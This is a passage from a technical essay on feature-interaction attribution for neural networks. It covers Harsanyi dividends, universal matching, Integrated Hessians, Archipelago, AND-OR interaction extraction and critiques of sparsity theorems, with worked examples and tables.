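| 2, 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 0 |

The dividends add up to 8, as efficiency requires. Under recursion, the dividend of players 2 and 3 is 1, because player 2 adds 3 when player 3 is present and 2 when player 3 is absent. That dividend is 1 whether or not player 1 is present, so the triple gets 0. Every group that contains player 1 and at least one other player scores 0, as the stronger version of dummy requires.

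Some recursive indices are still not efficient after the cap is removed. For the AND of three features, the Shapley interaction index adds up to 3.5 once the triple has a score, because its recursion starts from the Shapley values, which already divide the whole output among single features. The dividends start from each feature's effect when all the others are hidden. In the game above, these single scores add up to only 7, and the pair's score makes up the rest.

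Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, by contrast, both equal the dividends when k = n. *Learning to Understand* (2024), a paper on finding interactions through the Möbius transform, notes that they also equal the dividends at a lower k if the function has no effects above that order. The two therefore differ only in how they treat effects of order higher than k.

### Universal matching

Efficiency concerns only the model's outputs on the full input and the fully masked input. The dividends also satisfy a much stronger property called universal matching, which means that on every masked input, the dividends of the groups whose features are all visible add up to the model's output.

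v(S) = Σ over T⊆S of I(T), for every S⊆N.

The proof takes a few lines. Replace each I(T) by its definition, which gives

Σ over T⊆S of Σ over L⊆T of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(L).

Now collect the terms that contain one particular v(L). There is one for every T that lies between L and S. If S has r more features than L, then C(r, m) of these sets have m more features than L, so the coefficient of v(L) is

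Σ over m from 0 to r of C(r, m)·(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^r.

This is 0 unless r = 0, so only v(S) survives.

No other scores for the same groups have this property. To match the network's output on the fully masked input, the empty group's score must be v(∅). Matching the outputs with one visible feature then determines each single feature's score, matching those with two visible features determines each pair's score, and so on up to the full set.

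The property is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any v, whether v comes from a trained network, a network with random weights or a table of arbitrary numbers. For example, if the outputs for "none", "a", "b" and "a and b" are the first four digits of π (3, 1, 4 and 1), the dividends are 3, −2, 1 and −1, and they reproduce those outputs exactly.

Ren and colleagues arrange the dividends as a causal graph. Each group of features has a node, which switches on when the whole group is visible. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" switch on a node that pushes the output towards "calm down". They argue that matching the network's output on every masked input guarantees that the graph "encodes the same logic" as the network. But the same theorem provides a graph for the digits of π, which have no such logic. They also point out that earlier attribution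 methods can't reproduce the outputs on masked inputs, but those methods have far fewer numbers to do it with.

Matching also can't help anyone choose a baseline, because the matching error is zero for every baseline, even though the dividends can change a great deal. Ren and colleagues adjust the baseline values to make the dividends sparser, and call this the safest way to do so because the error stays at zero.

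### Synergies for continuous inputs

Many features are numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, and the model also has outputs for values between the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend the dividends to such inputs. Let F be the model, and let x_T be the input x with every feature outside T reset to its baseline. The synergy function of a group S is

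φ_S(x) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) F(x_T).

For a fixed x, a group's synergy is its Harsanyi dividend. As x varies, the synergy is a function rather than a single number. If F = a + bx₁² + c·sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² and the baseline is zero, the synergy is bx₁² for feature 1, c·sin x₂ for feature 2, dx₁x₂² for the pair, and the constant a for the empty group.

They prove that this is the only account of all 2ⁿ groups that meets four assumptions:

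- The scores of the non-empty groups add up to F(x) minus the baseline output. This is efficiency, which they call completeness.
- A group scores 0 if it contains a feature on which F does not depend.
- If a group scores 0 for some function G, adding G to F leaves the group's score for F unchanged.
- If F stays constant however the features in S vary while all others sit at their baselines, S scores 0. They call this the baseline test for interactions.

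To see why only one way of scoring the groups is possible, let F_S be F with every feature outside S held at its baseline. F − F_S is zero whenever those outside features are at their baselines, so S scores 0 for F − F_S by the baseline test. By the third assumption, S then has the same score for F as for F_S. Groups with a member outside S score 0 for F_S, because F_S depends only on the features in S. By completeness, the scores of S and its smaller subgroups must therefore add up to the total change in F_S, so the score of S is that total minus the scores of its smaller subgroups.

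Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call these assumptions modest. The first three are, but the baseline test is a stronger assumption because it makes a group's score depend only on what the group does when everything else is absent. Tsai and colleagues had objected to the same dependence in Shapley-Taylor. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge the related limit that these methods may be unsuitable for some models, which may have no baseline that represents absence.

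The account is also unique only for a given baseline. Suppose F = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 3. With a baseline of 0, the pair has a synergy of 9 and the single features have none. With a baseline of 1, each feature has a synergy of 2, the pair has 4, and the remaining 1 is the baseline output. Gevaert and Saeys show more generally that every valid way of splitting a function into a sum of effects of feature groups corresponds to some way of removing features, so changing the removal rule changes the "full account" too.

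### Attribution as a rule for sharing

A method that gives fewer scores than there are groups has to divide the groups' synergies among those scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe attribution methods by how they divide the synergies. The Shapley value splits each synergy equally among the members of its group. In the three-player game, the pair {2, 3} has a synergy of 1, which adds 0.5 to each member's score. Players 1, 2 and 3 therefore get 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

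The axioms limit how a synergy can be shared, as they did for a single AND in the uniqueness proofs. For example, efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole synergy, and the dummy axiom allows shares only within the group of features that produced it.

Equal shares can look crude when the formula is known. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of 0 and both inputs equal to 2. The output is 2¹⁰¹, and the Shapley value gives each feature half of it. The split must be equal because masking either feature gives 0, which makes the value function a scaled AND. A method needs the outputs at intermediate values to treat the two features differently.

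### Integrated Hessians and monomials

Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for single features, uses those intermediate values. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, averages the model's gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For a monomial (a product of powers), each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, so in x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, feature 1 gets 100/101 of the output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this more equitable, and it does reflect the different growth rates. But the output still falls to 0 if either feature returns to its baseline, so equal shares are better for showing what happens when a feature is missing.

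Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, obtain pairwise scores by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output. They first compute the score of feature i, then ask how much feature j contributed to that score. For i ≠ j, the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

where x′ is the baseline and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, so the method has the name Integrated Hessians. A feature's score for its effect on itself is its main effect.

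Janizek and colleagues propose their own axioms and show that the method satisfies them. All main effects and interactions must add up to the change in output from the baseline. A feature that interacts with nothing must have a main effect equal to its Integrated Gradients score. If only two features differ from the baseline, their main effects and their interaction must account for the whole change. The axioms also include linearity and symmetry. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Janizek and colleagues want this axiom to keep unimportant details of a network's structure out of its scores, but it also prevents the scores from distinguishing two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps.

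None of these axioms prevents a joint effect from being counted in the main effects. Suppose F = x₁ + x₁x₂², with a baseline of 0, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The output is 10, of which 1 comes from feature 1 alone and 9 from the product. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) derives formulas for how different methods treat this function. With these inputs, the formulas give the following scores.

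| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 4.5 | no score |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 6 | no score |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Integrated Hessians fails the baseline test because it gives feature 2 a main effect of 4, even though feature 2 has no effect unless feature 1 is present. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a 1/3 share of x₁x₂² and feature 2 a 2/3 share. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, which multiplies these shares, so the main effects get 1/9 and 4/9 of the product and the pair gets 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

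Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this problem by assigning each single-feature and pair synergy entirely to its own group and applying Integrated Hessians only to the rest. They also propose Sum of Powers, which divides synergies of more than k features among groups of size k, in proportion to the sum of each group's exponents. With k = 2, it assigns 1/4 of x₁x₂x₃² to {1, 2} and 3/8 to each pair that contains feature 3. Baniecki and colleagues instead hold feature i at its input value while measuring how the other features change its attribution, which separates feature i's own effect from its interactions.

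All of these choices concern products because of a theorem by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. It applies to functions that equal their Taylor series, a sum of monomials around the baseline. If a method is linear, and its scores for longer and longer partial sums approach its score for the function, then its scores for monomials determine its scores for all such functions. The theorem covers networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). The second derivatives of ReLU networks are zero wherever they exist, so to apply Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, without retraining. They cite a proof that this barely changes the outputs or the single-feature scores, but the interactions they report are those of the smoothed network.

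### Archipelago's different question

Janizek and colleagues applied their method to the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" and found positive interactions between the negative adjectives. One such adjective is enough to make the review negative, so each further one adds less. In *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) object that readers expect "bad" and "awful" to have a negative score together. Their framework, Archipelago, gives a group S the score v(S) − v(∅), which is the group's total effect when everything else is masked. If "bad" and "awful" each lower the output by 1 and together lower it by 1.5, the pair's dividend is +0.5 and its Archipelago score is −1.5. Both numbers are correct, because the Archipelago score is the sum of the dividends of all non-empty groups inside S.

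Archipelago's distinctive axiom is set attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, and each function is zero at the baseline, then each group's score must be the value of its own function. In x₁x₂ + x₃, the pair gets x₁x₂ and feature 3 gets x₃. The dividends give the same scores here, but if the first term were x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, they would split it among feature 1, feature 2 and the pair, whereas Archipelago would give it all to the pair.

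The axiom needs groups that don't overlap, so Tsang and colleagues merge any that do. If interactions link all the words in one connected chain, the explanation is a single group with the whole output as its score. Tsang and colleagues detect interactions by testing each pair in two contexts, one with all other features visible and one with all of them masked. This keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the square of the number of features, but it assumes that mixtures of visible and masked features create no interactions of their own. A majority vote among five features violates this assumption. When the other three features are visible, they already form a majority, and when they are masked, the pair can't form one, so every pair's discrete derivative is 0. Archipelago would then treat the five features as independent and give each a score of 0, although the output rises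 from 0 to 1 when all five are visible.

### The price of a complete account

The dividends avoid the cap, the merging and the leaks, but there is one for every masked input, which is more than a million for twenty words. Baniecki and colleagues say that research turned to indices with a maximum order because of this exponential growth.

A simple function can have many non-zero dividends. In Tsai and colleagues' team of 11, with a penalty of 0.1 per pair, the one exception for people working alone makes the dividend non-zero for all 2,036 groups of two or more people. The dividend is +1.9 for each pair, −3 for each triple, +4 for each group of four, and so on, up to −11 for the full team, which earns 5.5.

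A function that returns 1 if at least one of ten features is visible has 1,023 non-zero dividends, all of them +1 or −1. Zhang and colleagues shorten such lists by adding OR interactions, which switch on when any member of a group is visible, so this function needs only one interaction. But ten features then have 2,048 possible effects and still only 1,024 outputs to match, so matching the outputs no longer determines the scores. With or without OR interactions, the full list is easier to read than the outputs only if most of its entries are close to zero, and none of the seven axioms requires that.

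## Sparsity as a requirement, and the proofs that networks meet it

Harsanyi dividends reproduce any table of outputs exactly, even a random one, so an exact match can't show that a network has learned anything simple. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University therefore adds a requirement that almost all of the dividends should be close to zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, list three properties that interactions need if they are to count as faithful inference patterns:

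- **Sparsity.** On any one input, only a few interactions are salient. The usual threshold is 5% of the largest absolute score on that input.
- **Universal matching.** The interactions reproduce the output on every masked version of the input.
- **Transfer between samples.** The same salient interactions recur on different inputs from the same category, such as different motorbikes.

The group calls the salient interactions "interaction primitives". Its definition of faithfulness has broadened. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, defined faithfulness as matching alone and treated conciseness as a separate requirement that made the explanation understandable to people. In the list of three properties, sparsity is now part of the argument that the network really encodes the patterns.

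Because matching is automatic, the case for faithfulness depends on sparsity and transfer. Researchers have to measure transfer separately, because sparsity limits the number of interactions on each input, not the number across all inputs. A network could rely on thirty groups of patches for one picture and thirty different groups for the next. Its interactions would be sparse and match its output on both pictures, but none would transfer. Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that transfer follows from sparsity and matching, because a network whose salient interactions differed from input to input would hold an extremely large number of patterns, but sparsity on each input does not rule this out.

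### Sparsity depends on the building blocks

Harsanyi dividends describe a function as a sum of ANDs, but a sum of ORs or a sum of parities (a Fourier expansion) can describe it too. The parity of a group of features is +1 when an even number of them are visible and −1 when an odd number are.

Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The OR of three features, written in ANDs, is

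z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

That is seven terms for a function that needs only one OR term. The parity of three features is the product (1 − 2z₁)(1 − 2z₂)(1 − 2z₃), which expands to

1 − 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 4(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) − 8z₁z₂z₃.

Every dividend is non-zero, including the one for the empty group, and the largest belongs to the largest group. The Fourier expansion has a single term. The table lists how many terms each function needs, counting a constant as one term.

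| Function of three features | In ANDs | In ORs | In parities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| OR | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Parity | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Sparsity also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose each of ten visible features multiplies the output by 1.1, so that v(S) = 1.1 to the power |S|. The dividend of a group of k features is then 0.1 to the power k. All 1,023 non-empty groups have non-zero dividends, and 55 of them, the 10 single features and the 45 pairs, exceed 5% of the largest and so count as salient. The logarithm of the same output has only ten non-zero dividends, one per feature, so on that scale the features don't interact at all.

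Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that most dividends below the threshold are exactly zero, because adding and subtracting hundreds of outputs would leave a tiny remainder only by an unlikely coincidence. In this example, however, the tiny remainders follow from a smooth rule, and the threshold hides them.

Whether a function has few salient interactions therefore also depends on the choice of building blocks and output scale. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ANDs and ORs are not the only possible representation of what a network has learned, and write that their method projects the network's patterns onto the space of AND and OR interactions.

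### Splitting the output into ANDs and ORs

In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to make the verdict negative, which a single OR interaction can express. Li and Zhang define the OR score of a non-empty group S as

I_or(S) = −Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N\T),

and prove that no other OR scores reproduce v on every masked input. The formula is that of the dividend with "visible" and "hidden" exchanged, so the OR score is, up to its sign, the group's discrete derivative when everything else is visible.

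Either set of scores can reproduce v by itself, so using both requires a decision about which part of the output each should explain. Li and Zhang split the output on every masked input S into

v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S).

The first part gets AND scores and the second gets OR scores. The adjustments γ(S) are free variables, one for each masked input, so an input with ten features has 1,024 of them. Whatever their values, the two parts add up to v, and the scores match the output exactly. An optimiser then chooses the adjustments that minimise

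Σ over S⊆N of ( |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)| ).

This penalty on the sum of absolute values comes from LASSO, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero.

A second set of variables lets the optimiser alter each output slightly before computing the scores, because small errors in the outputs can become large errors in the dividends. If each output carries independent noise with variance σ², the dividend of a group S has noise with variance 2^|S|·σ², because it adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. For a group of ten features, the standard deviation is 32 times that of a single output. Li and Zhang suggest limiting each alteration to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), and later papers from their research group use limits between 1% and 4%. Li and Zhang acknowledge that this trades some faithfulness for conciseness. The scores no longer match the network's outputs exactly,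 but the error on each masked input stays within the limit.

Because the method looks for sparsity, it can create some of the sparsity it finds. With ANDs and ORs together, there are twice as many scores as outputs. A standard result about such minimisation problems guarantees a solution with no more non-zero scores than outputs, even when the outputs are random, so the method can remove about half of the scores for any network. If only a few dozen large scores remain, the outputs must have some structure of their own.

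That structure does not always pick out one list of interactions. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example

f = x₁∧x₂∧x₃ + x₂∧x₃ + x₃∧x₄ + x₄∨x₅,

where ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and each x is 0 or 1. One can leave it as three ANDs and one OR, or rewrite the OR as x₄ + x₅ − x₄∧x₅ and get six ANDs. A preference for fewer terms settles this case in favour of the first version.

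Sparsity doesn't determine which of two explanations to choose for the parity of three features. Both explanations in the next table start from a constant of 1 and reproduce all eight outputs.

| Term | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AND of each pair | +2 | 0 |
| OR of each pair | 0 | +2 |
| AND of all three | −6 | −2 |
| OR of all three | −2 | −6 |

With one feature visible, for example, the first explanation gives 1 − 2 = −1. The second gives 1 + 2 + 2 − 6 = −1, because a visible feature switches on two of the three pairs. Each explanation has five scores besides the constant, with absolute values that add up to 14, and no split of the output gives a smaller total. The penalty is therefore the same for both, even though the first treats each pair as an AND and the second treats each pair as an OR.

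Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a real network. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then extracted interactions from one sentence twice, starting the optimiser from different values of γ. The two lists of the 100 most salient interactions shared only 21% of their entries. Both came from the same network and sentence, so the difference can't reflect anything in the network. They had started from the principle that the sparsest explanation is usually the most faithful, but concluded that sparsity is not enough.

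They also proposed requiring that interactions transfer between models. Their method extracts interactions from several networks at once. For each group of features, the main penalty applies only to the largest absolute score among the networks. If one network requires a strong interaction between "black" and "dog", giving the others the same interaction adds little to the penalty, so the optimisation favours interactions that all the networks share. A second, weaker penalty on every score keeps redundant interactions out.

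This makes the lists more stable, but it also changes what they describe. The loss rewards shared interactions, so when the networks share many of them, part of that agreement comes from the method. Chen and colleagues regard unshared interactions as possible signs of overfitting, and they may be right about which patterns are useful. But an account of a network is less faithful if it leaves out a quirk that only that network has.

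### A bound on the number of salient interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues wanted to prove that sparsity is to be expected in well-trained networks. Their theorem concerns Harsanyi dividends and uses averages. Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the rise in output when the features in S become visible, and let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m features. They assume three conditions:

1. No interaction has an order above some number M, which is less than n.
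2. The average output never falls as more features become visible, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.
3. Masking does not reduce the average output too sharply. For some positive constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p·ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

They justify the first condition by arguing that an AND of 100 features would fail as soon as someone masked any one of them. They regard such a pattern as overfitted and rare in practice. The other two conditions describe how one would hope a classifier handles partly hidden objects. It should be more confident when more of the object is visible, and it should not lose nearly all of its confidence when some of the object is hidden.

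The proof begins by writing the averages in terms of dividends. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A group of k features is wholly visible in a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of the masked inputs that show m features. Since matching makes each output the sum of the visible groups' dividends,

ū(m) = Σ over k from 1 to M of [ C(m, k) / C(n, k) ]·A(k).

By the second and third conditions, each average lies between 0 and m^p·ū(1). Because M is smaller than n, the averages determine the totals A(k), so limits on the averages also limit the totals. Ren, Gao and colleagues express the result as

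A(k) = ( λ⁽ᵏ⁾·n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n )·ū(1),

where λ⁽ᵏ⁾ is between −1 and 1.

The last step goes from totals to numbers of interactions. A total can be small because there are few interactions, or because many positive and negative ones cancel. The cancellation factor measures the second possibility:

η⁽ᵏ⁾ = A(k) / Σ over groups of order k of |I(S)|.

If the positive dividends of some order add up to 3 and the negative ones to −2, the total is 1, the absolute values add up to 5, and η is 0.2. Each salient interaction contributes at least the threshold τ to the sum of absolute values. The number of salient interactions of order k is therefore at most

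|A(k)| / ( τ·|η⁽ᵏ⁾| ).

In the example, with a threshold of 0.1, there can be no more than 50.

The group often states the result more simply. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) omits η and puts the number of salient interactions on the order of n^κ/τ, with a measured κ between 0.9 and 1.2. The full theorem guarantees less than that, for two reasons.

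One is the exponent δ, which the theorem limits only through a weighted sum of the coefficients λ⁽ᵏ⁾. The theorem proves only that this sum is not zero. If the coefficients for different orders have opposite signs, the sum can be close to zero and δ can be large. For example, suppose there are ten features and the output is 1 when at least one of the first nine is visible, and 0 otherwise. The output does not depend on the tenth feature, so there is no interaction of order 10 and the first condition holds with M = 9. The average output is 0 with no features visible, 0.9 with one visible and 1 with more, so the second condition holds, and the third holds for any p above 0.16. Yet 511 of the 1,024 dividends are non-zero, each either +1 or −1. Their totals for successive orders are 9, −36, 84, −126 and so on, which are large but nearly cancel in the averages.

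This function meets all three conditions but is very far from sparse, at least in ANDs. It can do both because M is close to n. With ten features and M = 9, the first condition excludes only one group, the full set. When M is small and there are many features, the averages have to lie on a polynomial of low degree, which constrains the totals much more. But a small M by itself also limits the number of interactions, to at most 55 for ten features and M = 2.

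The other reason is η, which has the sum of the absolute values of all dividends of one order in its denominator. Anyone who knows that sum has normally computed the dividends already and can count the salient ones, although Ren, Gao and colleagues say that their conditions guarantee sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions. Without η, the conditions limit only the totals, in which positive and negative dividends can cancel. They treat strong cancellation as a separate case and point out that the bound remains well below the number of possible groups unless η is exponentially small, but they don't prove that η stays above such values.

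### Tests on language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They took the openings of 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and explained each model's prediction of the next word. In each opening, they chose ten meaningful words as features and left the other words visible throughout. They set M to 9 and removed small noise from the outputs before computing the dividends.

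| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that meet the second condition | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Salient interactions, samples that meet it | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Salient interactions, samples that fail it | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| Bound from the theorem | 197.8 | 293.2 | 184.2 |

The interaction counts and the bounds are averages per sample, out of 1,024 possible interactions. The counts compared with the bound include only interactions up to order 9, but leaving out the higher orders barely changes them. The bound is six to seven times the actual count. A small network trained on a table of television news data gave a similar result, with 54 salient interactions and a bound of 229. Its threshold was 10% of the largest score instead of 5%. In the language models, p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5.

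These counts are good evidence that the dividends are sparse on the chosen words after noise removal, but weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation of that sparsity. Samples that fail the second condition have roughly one and a half to two times as many salient interactions as the others, so the condition is associated with sparsity. But those samples still average no more than 80 salient interactions out of 1,024. Something other than the three conditions must keep the number low in them, and it may do so in the other samples too.

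The way Ren, Gao and colleagues selected sentences also made the second condition easier to meet. They discarded sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", and those where revealing all ten words raised the output by less than a set amount (1 for OPT, 2 for LLaMA and 3 for Aquila). This was a reasonable way to keep only meaningful and confident predictions, but it means that the output for every remaining sample already rose clearly between no words revealed and all ten revealed. The share of samples that meet the condition could be lower for ordinary text.

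### Five cases without sparsity

Ren, Gao and colleagues also describe five situations in which they expect the dividends not to be sparse.

- **Random noise.** If each output contains an independent random error, the errors accumulate in the larger groups, and few dividends are close to zero.
- **Outputs that depend only on how many features are visible.** The authors' example is an output of +1 when the number is odd and −1 when it is even. All the dividends of odd order are then positive and all those of even order negative.
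- **Large ORs.** A network might recognise the sky by finding at least one blue patch among many, which produces a large number of AND terms.
- **Periodic functions.** Their example is the sine of the sum of the visible features.
- **Tasks that need every feature.** An example is deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

They tested the last case by training a small network on 1,000 random strings of ten digits until it classified all of them correctly. They measured values of p between about 9.9 and 19.7. With ten features, n^p is at least several billion, but there are only 1,024 interactions, so a bound that grows with n^p is useless here.

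For periodic functions, the result depends on the size of the features. If every feature has the value a, a dividend of order k is at most (2·sin(a/2))^k in absolute value. When a is below π/3, this bound shrinks as the order rises, so larger groups soon become negligible. Above π/3 the bound grows, and large groups can dominate. Networks trained on modular arithmetic compute with periodic functions, so such cases arise in practice.

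The authors justify setting these cases aside. They would remove noise before extracting interactions and treat a large OR as one concept. They write that "there are no inference patterns for classification" in parity. This is hard to accept, because parity has an exact rule that fits in one sentence, and a network that has learned it has learned a pattern. The rule looks patternless only when written as a sum of ANDs, while its Fourier expansion has one term. A large OR looked just as complicated until the group added ORs to its building blocks.

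The list therefore shows which simple functions ANDs describe badly. A network that computes one of these functions could have many salient dividends without being complicated. A network with few salient dividends does not necessarily use ANDs either, since a function can have few large dividends for other reasons, as the product of factors of 1.1 does.

### Monotonicity and smoothness

In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two criteria and extended the argument to AND and OR interactions together. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all masked inputs with k visible features, scaled so that v̄(0) = 0 and the output on the intact input is below 1. Monotonicity requires v̄(k) to rise with k. Smoothness requires the rise to be fairly even:

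| v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k) | ≤ C/n for every k from 0 to n − 2,

where C is a constant. The expression on the left is the change from one step's gain to the next. It is zero when each extra feature adds the same amount on average.

The new criteria require neither a maximum order nor the exponent p, and the smoothness criterion addresses one of the earlier gaps. In the example with nine features in an OR, the first visible feature adds 0.9 on average and the second adds 0.1. The gain falls by 0.8, so the function fails the smoothness criterion unless C is at least 8. Either way, the function needs only one term if OR terms are allowed.

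From the sequence of averages, Zhang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the number of salient interactions:

U = Q / (η·ε).

Here ε is both the permitted matching error and the threshold for a salient interaction. Each order has one total for its AND scores and another for its OR scores. Q is the smallest sum of the absolute values of these totals that reproduces all the averages to within ε. The factor η, which again measures cancellation, is the sum of the absolute values of the totals divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the individual scores.

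Zhang and colleagues estimate Q by sampling rather than deriving a general formula for it from the two criteria. For each combination of n, C and ε, they draw 10,000 sequences of averages that meet both criteria, compute Q for each, and report the value that 95% of them do not exceed. They choose the range of C to fit what they observe in real networks. This is a sensible way to learn what is typical, but the reported value isn't a limit for every function that meets the criteria, since 5% of the sampled sequences exceed it. The sequences are also drawn uniformly at random, which is not how networks produce them.

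They also measure η instead of deriving it. On language models, η averages 0.376 and exceeds 0.1 for 96.6% of samples. On image classifiers, it averages 0.247 and exceeds 0.1 for 86.9% of samples. Cancellation makes the bound 2.7 times as large when η is 0.376 and ten times as large when η is 0.1, so for most samples it weakens the bound but does not make it useless.

But the argument needs these measurements, because the criteria constrain very little. With ten features there are eleven averages and 1,024 outputs. Any pattern that averages to zero among masked inputs with the same number of visible features escapes both criteria. Take, for example,

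v(S) = 0.09·|S| + 0.1·(z₁ − z₂)·(1 − 2z₃)·(1 − 2z₄)⋯(1 − 2z₁₀).

Exchanging features 1 and 2 reverses the sign of the second part, so that part averages to zero for every number of visible features. The averages rise in a straight line from 0 to 0.9, and the function meets both criteria however small C is. But it has 520 non-zero dividends, and the largest is 25.6 in absolute value even though the output never exceeds 1. Even with OR interactions allowed, the absolute values of the scores add up to more than 51. In terms of dividends, η is below 0.001. The function also meets all three of the earlier conditions, with M = 9 and p = 1.

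Nobody would expect a trained network to compute this function, and the measured values of η suggest that networks rarely come close to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that two common criteria lead to sparse interactions when there is also little cancellation, although their description of the result omits the condition on cancellation. They found that the criteria hold for most samples in the networks they tested, and they also measured cancellation in networks.

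Other work from the same group suggests that cancellation can vary a lot during training. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked the interactions in several language models during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions. Most of these were high-order, and their positive and negative effects cancelled almost completely. As training continued and the models began to overfit, many new interactions of the same kind appeared.

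Unlike η, their measure of cancellation also lets interactions of different orders offset one another, so a low value on their measure does not prove that η is low. But it does show that the amount of cancellation is not a fixed property of well-built networks. A bound that divides by η has to be recalculated as a model trains.

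## What axioms about inputs and outputs cannot guarantee

The sparsity theorems and the axioms concern the value function v and the scores calculated from it. None of them refers to anything inside the network, which limits what they can establish, whichever axioms an index satisfies.

**Proposition.** If two networks have the same value function v, any rule that calculates interaction scores from v alone gives both networks identical scores. If only one of the networks takes a particular step, anyone who infers that step from the scores will be wrong about the other network.

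Both networks have the same v, so the rule gives them the same scores, and anyone who draws a conclusion from the scores alone must draw it about both networks. Further axioms don't help, because they only narrow the choice among rules that all give the two networks the same scores. Sparsity doesn't help either, because if one network's interactions are sparse, so are the other's.

### Three networks for one function

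Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ again be 1 for a visible feature and 0 for a hidden one, and compare these networks, where ReLU(x) = max(0, x):

A = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 2)

B = ReLU( ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) + z₃ − 1 ).

A and B agree whenever all three values lie between 0 and 1, which includes the eight masked inputs. If z₁ + z₂ is at least 1, the inner unit of B outputs z₁ + z₂ − 1, so B gives the same output as A. If z₁ + z₂ is below 1, the inner unit outputs 0 and the final unit receives z₃ − 1, which can't be positive, so B outputs 0. A also outputs 0 in this case, because the three values add up to less than 2.

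On the masked inputs, both networks compute the AND of three features, so only the triple has a non-zero dividend. Yet B has an inner unit that outputs 1 exactly when features 1 and 2 are both visible, and A has no such unit. Other indices also fail to capture this difference. With a maximum order of 2, Faith-Shap gives the pair {1, 2} a score of 1/2, but it gives {1, 3} and {2, 3} the same score, although B has no unit for either. The symmetry axiom requires these equal scores because the three features are interchangeable in v, though not in B.

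The difference matters to anyone who wants to edit the network. A has no inner unit, but an engineer can fix B's inner unit at 1, and B then outputs 1 whenever feature 3 is visible, whether or not the other two are.

A and B do differ outside the cube: at z = (0, 0, 2), A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. One might hope that testing enough unusual inputs would always expose a difference in mechanism. A third network rules that out:

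C = ReLU( ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) − ReLU(1 − z₁ − z₂) + z₃ − 1 ).

For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so C gives the same output as A on every input. But C has the same inner unit for "1 and 2" as B. No experiment on outputs alone can therefore distinguish A from C.

### Why researchers wanted this property

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made it an axiom that an attribution method must give the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. They called this implementation invariance and gave two reasons for it. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the input features, and that definition doesn't mention implementation. Second, a network may have more parameters than it needs, so that two different settings produce the same function. Training could end at either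 one, depending on the random starting values, and they did not want the attributions to depend on which.

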